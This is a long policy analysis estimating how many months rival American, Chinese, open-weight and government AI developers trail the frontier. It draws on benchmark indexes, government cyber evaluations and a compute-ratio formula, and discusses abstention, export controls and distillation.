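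xAI's compute seems to have made up for less efficient training. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after xAI announced Grok 3. Claude scored almost three points higher, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained it with less than a tenth of the compute. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and also scored higher. Grok 4 may have used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, though Epoch AI labels its estimates for both models speculative.

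xAI came close to the frontier but then fell back, and none of its models had set an ECI record by June 2026. Grok 4.20 was two to three months behind when it came out in February 2026. Epoch AI's model comparison *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a score of 155 for a model xAI released on 8 July. The frontier had reached that level between December and February, so xAI was five to seven months behind.

### How a company that has fallen back returns: Meta

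Meta has been close to the frontier, well behind it, and close again in under two years. Llama 3.1-405B was only one to two months behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was seven to nine months behind.

Meta's next advance on the index came a year later, and its best public model kept falling further behind in the meantime. By early April 2026, Meta was at a level the frontier had passed almost 19 months earlier. The release of Muse Spark then cut the gap to about four months. Meta had gained 21.5 ECI points in a year, while the frontier gained about 13.

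A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain Llama 4's weak performance, because Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with about a seventeenth of the compute it had used for Llama 3.1-405B nine months earlier. Meta responded in the summer of 2025 by setting up a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a largely new team. Meta released Muse Spark about nine months later. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Muse Spark, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the new researchers and how much from larger training runs.

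A company that already has data centres and money can catch up in about a year, and one that starts from nothing needs about two. These figures come from companies that succeeded, and other rich companies have done worse. Amazon's Nova Pro, released in December 2024, scored 123.7, below the version of GPT-4 released 21 months earlier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Amazon trained it with less than a third of GPT-4's compute. Wealth helps only if a company spends it on very large training runs and has people who know how to carry them out.

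### Why release dates can mislead in both directions

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody can plan, train and test a frontier model in 23 days, so OpenAI must have been well advanced with its own model when Google's came out. Because the two companies were working in parallel, the 23-day lag is almost no help in estimating how long OpenAI would have needed if it had started from Google's release.

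The same applies to Google's lead in the spring of 2025, and in this case OpenAI's unreleased model was publicly known. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. If the December version was about as good as the released one, Google led only among models that the public could use. xAI took 2.8 months to match o3 counting from its release, but 6.6 months counting from its announcement.

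Release dates can also make a follower look slower than it is. A company with a finished model may wait for a safety review, for enough chips to serve its customers, or for a better moment to announce it. The two launches on 5 February 2026 may have been a coincidence, but companies have a reason to launch on the same day as a rival, which is to deny it a week as the undisputed leader.

thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a more recent case. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that a newer Anthropic model, which the company was using internally, made its AI research about 1.9 times as fast. The model that Anthropic released in November was a variant of an older one. thezvi thinks that the two are reasonably close in capability, so a rival that matched the November release would not be far behind Anthropic's best.

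These errors don't fully cancel out. The very short lags are the least reliable data behind the ten-week median, because in most of those cases two companies were finishing similar projects at about the same time.

### How long one company's abstention would last

If the leading company decided not to build its next model, another company would release an equally capable one about ten weeks after the leader would have, based on the record from 2024 to mid-2026. The delay could be as short as three weeks or as long as five months. It can be even shorter for a narrower set of skills. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Claude Mythos Preview in cyber tests, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

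If the leader wants to keep a capability from existing anywhere, the relevant date is when a rival first has the model, which is weeks or months before the rival sells it. In the cases where two companies were working in parallel, the capability would have existed almost as soon even if the leader had abstained.

If several companies abstained, the delay would be longer, but by less than one might expect. If OpenAI and Google had both abstained at GPT-5's level, Anthropic would have reached that level with Opus 4.6 six months after OpenAI actually did, or in less than four months if one counts Opus 4.5. xAI reached it twelve days after Opus 4.6, so adding Anthropic to the agreement would have extended the delay by only those twelve days. Even if xAI had also joined, Meta would have reached that level after eight months.

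By 2026, an agreement to hold back between just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, might have caused a longer delay than before. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, and Anthropic took 84 days to match it. None of the other three American companies had a scored model at that level by mid-June, more than three months after the release. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back at that point, the other three would have needed longer than the usual ten weeks to catch up.

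All these estimates come from a period when leaders released their models and rivals could learn from them. Without that help, a rival might take longer. If one company holds back on its own, a reasonable central estimate is that a domestic rival will sell an equivalent model in two to four months. A company that needs six months for safety work is therefore unlikely to gain enough time by acting alone.

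## How far behind are Chinese, open-weight and state-backed developers?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight developers four to eight months behind the frontier, while an American rival usually catches up with the leader in about ten weeks. No government-run project is known to be that close.

Several of these estimates come from Epoch AI, which tracks both groups on the ECI. It estimated the lag of open-weight models in October 2025, and Edwards and Emberson updated the figure in May 2026. Epoch AI has also compared China with the United States. Two government bodies run their own tests. The American center, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The British institute, UK AISI, published a cybersecurity study that same month, titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight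 Models on Cyber?*. The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

| Source and date | Measure | Pair compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 |
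| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Benchmarks in four fields | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Leading open-weight and closed models | 4–7 (6–10 in 2025) |
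| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | Open-weight and closed models | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6–7 |

These are all backward-looking gaps between public models, so none of them includes the time that leaders hold models before release.

### Why four months and seven months can both be right

Open-weight models trail by an average of four months and Chinese models by seven, even though most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Much of the difference comes from the periods the two averages cover. The seven-month average runs from 2023, when Chinese companies were much further behind, to December 2025. The four-month average starts in January 2026.

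The followers were also different for much of that time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open-weight model, was only one to two months behind the frontier in July 2024. Models like that shortened the average lag for open-weight models but not for Chinese ones, which is how open-weight models could average three months behind between January 2023 and October 2025 while Chinese models averaged seven over nearly the same period. The WeirdML data showed the same difference before July 2024.

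On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which became both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model. It scores 151.6 in the table Epoch AI published with its May estimate. Qwen 3.6 Max, a Chinese model without public weights that Alibaba previewed the same day, scores 150.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score five months earlier, so on that day both Chinese and open-weight developers were five months behind.

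The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a growing lag, because the average gap in points rose only from 7 to 8 and few open-weight models have set a record since January 2026. The error in a single score can matter more than a change this small, as it did for Kimi K3.

### What happens when a company closes its next model

"Chinese" describes where a developer is based, and "open-weight" describes whether it releases a model's weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open-weight, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max is Chinese and closed. A company can therefore change the open-weight lag by releasing or withholding a model's weights, even if its ability to build models stays the same.

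If Moonshot had sold K2.6 only through its own service, the best open-weight model in late April would have been Z.ai's GLM-5.1. It scored 149.9, just below GPT-5, which was eight months older. The open-weight lag would then have been eight months instead of five, while China's lag would still have been five.

If every Chinese company had closed its models, the open-weight lag would have grown far more. The best remaining open-weight model with an ECI score would have been gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8. The frontier passed that level with o1 in December 2024, 16 months before April 2026. An American or European open-weight model without an ECI score may have been better, but it would have needed to be much better to bring the lag back to five months.

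Companies that release open-weight models sometimes keep later ones closed. Meta published the Llama weights but later kept Muse Spark closed. Alibaba, which has released many of the most popular open-weight models, sells Qwen 4 only through its API, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, so for a time customers in China and elsewhere could use the model but not download it.

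So forecasting the open-weight lag partly means forecasting business decisions. The Chinese lag is the better figure for judging what China can do, and the open-weight lag is better for judging what an anonymous person with rented chips can do.

### How DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight months behind

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report suggested a smaller gap. On those, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI ran different tests and found that V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

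Two of the nine benchmarks in the set have questions that are not public. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that a few outside companies may have seen. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. In it, the model has to translate a command-line program from one programming language into another.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
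| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
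| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To combine the scores, CAISI used a simpler version of the ECI formula without the slope, so the chance of success on a task is σ(capability − difficulty). CAISI fitted this to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then scaled it so that 200 more points mean about three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

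Outsiders cannot check the answers on PortBench or the semi-private puzzles. CAISI is also part of the US government, and DeepSeek's main competitors are American, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that it chose tests on which a Chinese model would do badly.

CAISI says it committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. It also ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check the setup. That rules out a crude error, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's word about the advance commitment.

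The better reply is that the result doesn't depend on the two hidden tests alone. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses public security puzzles. The gap there was 14 percentage points, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks. Anyone can also download V4 Pro and run their own private tests on it. The WeirdML researchers, who have no connection with CAISI, found open-weight models 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks.

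A stronger objection is to how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. On these nine tests, the cyber benchmark gets 20% of the weight, the visual puzzles 20% and PortBench 10%, so half of V4 Pro's result comes from the three tests on which it did worst against Opus 4.6. The three mathematics tests share 20%, and they barely separate the models because all the scores are close to 100%.

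I don't think these weights are unfair, because a model that can solve school competition problems and can't port a program is behind in a way that matters. But someone who mostly wanted answers to science questions would have judged V4 Pro to be much less than eight months behind the frontier.

The choice of fields also makes it hard to tell whether China has since gained ground. In July CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The gap in the earlier evaluation was eight months, but the July tests left out abstract reasoning, one of the fields in which V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, which both evaluations used, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.6, which scored 60%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

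CAISI made some choices that helped the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. For example, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests, and the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

More Chinese companies are now near the top. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro then took its place, and in June GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world. If one of these companies ran out of money or chips, another would probably be close behind it.

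### How large the gap is in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has its own estimates because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best hacking tools. UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest are for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest are for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

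GLM-5.2 lagged by four months at every level of difficulty on these tasks, so its overall score did not come from doing well only on the easy ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. UK AISI chose these 70 tasks from a larger set to compare the results with its 2025 tests, when the lag was 6–10 months. That makes the narrowing more credible, although UK AISI ran the earlier tests internally and outsiders can't inspect them.

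The other kind of test was a long simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on it. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier itself. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore exceed the 4–7 month range in UK AISI's headline.

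UK AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them. A model can stall in a long attack either because it doesn't know how to take the next step or because it loses track of its plan after many hours. Losing track of the plan would affect office work as much as hacking.

CAISI reached a similar estimate with other tests. It found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which puts the lag at a little over four months. However, both bodies compared GLM-5.2 with the frontier of February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever measured. On CAISI's test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. UK AISI warns that its estimate cannot be used to predict how long open-weight models will need to make the same jumps.

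The later results suggest that they need longer than four months. Kimi K3 came out in July, three months after Mythos Preview, and performed well below the leading American models in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. It did better than GLM-5.2 and completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. The two institutes did not give a lag in months, and their overall cyber score for K3 relies on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the result is rough.

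Epoch AI's figure of 6–7 months is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. If Epoch AI counted from the launch, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier as it stood in January or February, before the April jumps. Four months after those jumps, no open-weight model had matched them. The cyber lag probably shrank between 2025 and early 2026 and has probably grown since.

All these tests gave each model the same number of attempts or the same amount of text to work with, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At the prices UK AISI lists, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. If V4 Pro's failures were partly bad luck, the lag would be shorter at equal cost than in these tests, but the extra runs would not help if V4 Pro always got stuck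 at the same step.

### What the rankings have shown since the summer

Newspapers mostly report rankings, which changed a lot in the second half of 2026. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies released several better models, and a model drops one place for each new model that beats it, whether by a little or a lot.

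In October, however, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's claim that the gap was 3%. The claim was based on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. That is a gap of 28% by Bloomberg's method. The increase from 3% eight weeks earlier does not mean China fell that far behind, because the two gaps come from indexes that test different things, and Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models. Neither gap shows how many months China needs to catch up.

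Tom's Hardware also suggests a lag of up to nine months. It starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and assumes that tighter chip rules and new defences against distillation will add to that. The nine-month figure is a forecast of what those restrictions might do. The article cites Epoch AI's 6–7 months in support, but treats that figure as the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 in general intelligence. Epoch AI's figure covers only cyber capabilities and compares GLM-5.3 with an older frontier.

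Still, the size of the November gap is some evidence that the lag is growing. A five-month estimate fitted Kimi K3 in July but may be too short for the end of the year.

### How long until frontier performance runs on one graphics card

Kimi K3's weights are public, but few people can run the model at home. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone would take 44 cards.

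In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Its newer scores allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, is a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, that model takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming card with memory left over. Epoch AI gives it a score of 144.9, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed on 16 April 2025, so the lag was a little over ten months.

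That is still within a year, but the estimate is uncertain. The confidence interval for the score runs from 141.0 to 151.4, and Epoch AI tested the version on Alibaba's servers rather than a compressed one, which would usually be less accurate. Small models may also do better on benchmarks than in varied work, because they can store fewer facts.

The gap between models people can run at home and large open-weight models is now also wide. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Qwen 3.8-27B, which can run locally, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Inkling 2 Mini, a new model from the American company Thinking Machines, also scored 20.

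The ten-month lag before a version runs on home computers matters only to people who can't or won't rent a server with many chips, perhaps because they don't want a hosting company to have a record of them.

### Which governments have built models of their own

A government can pay for a model, lend chips to a company, or employ the researchers and run the training itself. Most national AI programmes do one of the first two.

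China's state support for AI is large, but companies make the country's best models. Zhipu, now Z.ai, for example, has both state and private backing. Researchers from Tsinghua, a public university, founded it in 2019, and Epoch AI credits the university as a co-developer of GLM-4.6. In 2025 the company took money from funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. It then listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July investors valued it at about $65 billion, as CAISI reports. GLM-4.6 was about nine months behind the frontier when it came out in September 2025.

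The Chinese project that most resembled a government laboratory was Wu Dao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute with state funding. In June 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though it used only some of them at a time. The academy is no longer among the developers of China's leading models.

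Qian, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers often mistake the Chinese government's stated ambitions for existing capabilities. Qian gives data as one example. Beijing calls data a national strategic asset, but Chinese companies have little reason to share theirs with each other, and the industry that produces specialised training data is still young. A five-year plan is evidence of what a government wants, but the lag behind the leading developer doesn't shorten until somebody trains a model.

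The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, came fairly close to the frontier in September 2023, when it released Falcon 180B. Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, placed the model somewhere between GPT-3.5, then nine months old, and GPT-4, then six months old. Falcon's lag was therefore in the same range as China's today. The institute then turned to much smaller models. Another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released the reasoning model K2 Think in September 2025, but its researchers started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and is building enormous data centres, so its lack of recent frontier models is partly a choice.

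European governments have spent less. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was then 13 months old. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium with European Union funding, has a budget of about €37 million for a family of models, while OpenAI's chief executive has said GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million to train.

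Europe's strongest developer is Mistral, a private French company whose investors include a French state bank. Epoch AI gives Mistral's Medium 3 model, from May 2025, a score of 134.9, with a wide margin of error. The frontier had passed that score about eight months earlier.

India's government rents chips to companies at a subsidised price and in April 2025 chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model. Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026 and compared it with DeepSeek-R1, which was then 13 months old. If that comparison is fair, Sarvam's model was at least 14 months behind the frontier, because o1 had passed R1's level a month before R1 came out. But Sarvam designed the model mainly for Indian languages, and a general index does not measure most of its ability in them.

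The United States government has not built a frontier model either. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. The president ordered the more limited Genesis Mission a year later, which directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and to train models for research, with help from private companies. American officials still get the best general models from companies. To measure the most that Mythos Preview could do, CAISI tested a version that the public could not buy, with some of the safeguards switched off.

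A secret project would not appear in any of these comparisons, but it would still need about as many chips as xAI probably used for Grok 3 (100,000), the electricity to run them, and several hundred specialists whose absence AI companies would notice. A government that wanted a frontier model quickly would do better to take over a company that already had one, and it would then be as far behind the leader as that company was.

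## How far can followers get with their own compute and ideas?

A follower that trains its own model without using the leader's has only its own chips and researchers. Suppose it has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods. It can still build today's frontier model later, because companies keep buying more chips, and better algorithms and data get more out of each one. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. The lag is the time the follower's effective compute takes to grow tenfold.

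### How to convert a compute disadvantage into months

Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let effective compute grow by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where gᵗ = R. Solving for t gives:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

With R = 10 and g = 15, the lag is 2.303 / 2.708 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

Nobody knows g precisely. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, or quadrupled every year. If better algorithms multiply that by three or four, g is between 12 and 16. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that on compute alone China should be about 13 months behind. These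 figures imply a g of about 13.

| Yearly growth of effective compute (g) | Lag if R = 5 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.6 months | 25.2 months | 50.3 months |
| 5 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 15 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| 60 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 |

A hundredfold disadvantage sets a follower back only twice as long as a tenfold one. For the same reason, a leader that gave up half its compute would lose only about three months of its lead at g = 15. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues from this that American companies would lose less by slowing down than many people expect.

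The real lag is shorter than the formula predicts. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage in compute at one to two orders of magnitude, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. At g = 15, the formula gives a lag of 10 to 20 months, but Epoch AI has measured an average of seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, credits distillation with closing about half the gap.

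### What the formula assumes

In the formula, capability depends only on effective compute. A company that uses its chips badly will be further behind than R indicates, as xAI was with Grok 3.

It also assumes that the follower learns of each new algorithm as soon as the leader does. If algorithms improve threefold a year and g is 15, getting every improvement a year late adds only about five months to the follower's lag.

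R is harder to choose, because a country's chips are split among companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. That is a ratio of five, which gives a lag of seven months at g = 15. But Google, which probably had the most compute of any company, had only about 15% of the world total, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. *Why America Wins* also describes a scenario in which China puts 10% of the world's compute into a single national project while the leading American company has 15–20%. The ratio would then be 1.5 to 2, and the lag only two or three months.

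China had not done this by December 2026, when Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were still building separate models. But it is the quickest way for China to shorten its lag without more chips.

### Why cheaper training does not remove the leader's advantage

As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach any given level, so one might expect the leader's advantage to shrink. Pilz and colleagues argue that it often won't. In their model a developer spends i dollars on training. The price performance of hardware, f_h, converts the dollars into computing operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p:

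p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve every year, so a fixed level of performance costs less and more developers can afford it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys more performance, for the richest developers as well as the poorest (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability X appears once a model is good enough. At first nobody can afford to train a model with X. After one round of improvements the biggest spender can, after another a middling company can, and eventually an individual with a small budget can too. By then the biggest spender has gone far beyond X.

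In that version of the model, every budget stays constant and everyone has the same algorithms. In practice, leaders raise their spending fastest. The computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, less than a twentieth of GPT-4's cost three years later. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. Some large companies also design their own chips, and probably pay less for them than outsiders do.

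A performance ceiling helps followers. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from further improvement while poorer ones catch up. Some dangerous capabilities may also have a ceiling. If a model can already break into a particular system, an attacker has little use for a better one.

Pilz and colleagues expect that the largest developers will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, which gives them time to prepare defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that a lead helps as much in biology, because even with a very capable protein model, a developer may not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker one.

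### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, which means the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Pilz and colleagues' separate figures for the causes give a similar rate. The compute needed halved every nine months and the computing chips gave per dollar doubled every two years, which together make a factor of about 3.6 a year.

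The compute needed to match an existing model's capability may be falling much faster. The high estimate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a factor of 60 a year. In the discussion of the post, the slopes at three levels of capability imply a factor of 16 to 26 a year. One critic there objects that measuring the compute needed to reach benchmark scores exaggerates algorithmic progress. The critic also argues that estimates based on pretraining understate it because they leave out distillation and post-training, and considers a factor of three too low.

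This disagreement matters a great deal for chip policy. If a follower's chip supply stopped growing, it would have only the algorithmic part of g left. To make up a factor of ten, it would need 25 months if algorithms improved threefold a year, 10 months at sixteenfold, and 7 months at sixtyfold. If the highest estimate is right, export controls should add rather little to the lag. But the high estimates probably include some benefit from training on stronger models' outputs, which would make them too optimistic for a follower working alone.

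### Can a follower out-invent the leader, or re-create its inventions?

A follower could do better than the formula predicts by inventing better methods than the leader, or by copying the leader's methods without repeating most of the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether either approach helps developers with little compute more than those with plenty. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap between them stays the same size.

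Epoch AI expects leaders to invent faster than followers. Developers need compute to find out whether a method works at scale, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google, which invented the Transformer, and OpenAI, which came up with reasoning models, both had plenty of compute. Followers might still out-invent the leader, because scarcity forces them to economise and a risky idea costs less to try in a small training run.

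The leaders also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. China produces a very large number of good researchers, but AI Futures Project doubts that this can make up for having fewer chips. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as today's best, would make progress only 25 times faster, because they would run short of compute for experiments. Having two to four times as much talent would make very little difference.

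Followers have had more success re-creating inventions. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months knew the outline of its design but not its exact architecture or training tricks. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

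Reasoning models spread faster still. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic had re-created the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. With R = 10, the formula gives a lag of ten months, but R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. The formula would give 4.3 months only if effective compute grew about 600-fold a year. Progress may briefly be that fast just after a breakthrough, while developers are finding easy improvements to a new method, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate from that rate.

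Followers still need a lot of compute for research, even when they can copy others. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models. It did this by matching each company's spending to the models it released about three months later. If a follower could look up what works, it would not need most of those experiments.

Knowledge also flows in both directions. American companies read DeepSeek's papers, and some researchers move from poorer laboratories to richer ones. Economists find large spillovers between firms in the same industry, but not tenfold ones. In one study Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in other firms' research spending raised a firm's own market value by 2–3%. Epoch AI concludes that neither route is likely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute, although another breakthrough like reasoning models could prove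 it wrong.

### How much difference DeepSeek's efficiency makes

The best argument against that conclusion is the engineering Chinese companies have already done. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described it to a US House committee in April. Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek developed a form of attention (the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another) that needs less compute and memory, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built another form of attention that handles texts of up to a million tokens.

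Chan thinks distillation cannot fully explain Chinese progress, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, says it is far from the main cause. Both are probably right that Chinese researchers would keep making good models without distillation. But much of the work Chan describes makes models cheaper to run, which frees some chips for training but does less to reduce the cost of training. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their methods, so American companies can use the same savings on ten times as many chips.

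DeepSeek's famous cost figure of about $6 million covered only a final training run, so the company saved less than it appeared to. AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, and points out that DeepSeek had bought many chips just before American sanctions took effect. DeepSeek's record shows that a follower can match the leaders' efficiency, or exceed it for a while, but it isn't evidence that a follower can stay ten times as efficient.

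### Where Chinese developers get their chips

China's supply of chips depends mostly on American rules. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China. The United States restricted exports of AI chips in 2022, and in December 2024 it restricted exports of the fast memory they need.

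According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only 16 times as much available, largely because China gets so many American chips. At g = 15, a ratio of 50 would put China 17 months behind on compute, and a ratio of 16 puts it 12 months behind. This suggests that foreign chips save China about five months, though the comparison is rough because the first ratio is for production and the second is for existing stock. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore count smuggled compute, along with distillation, as a capability that China derives from the United States.

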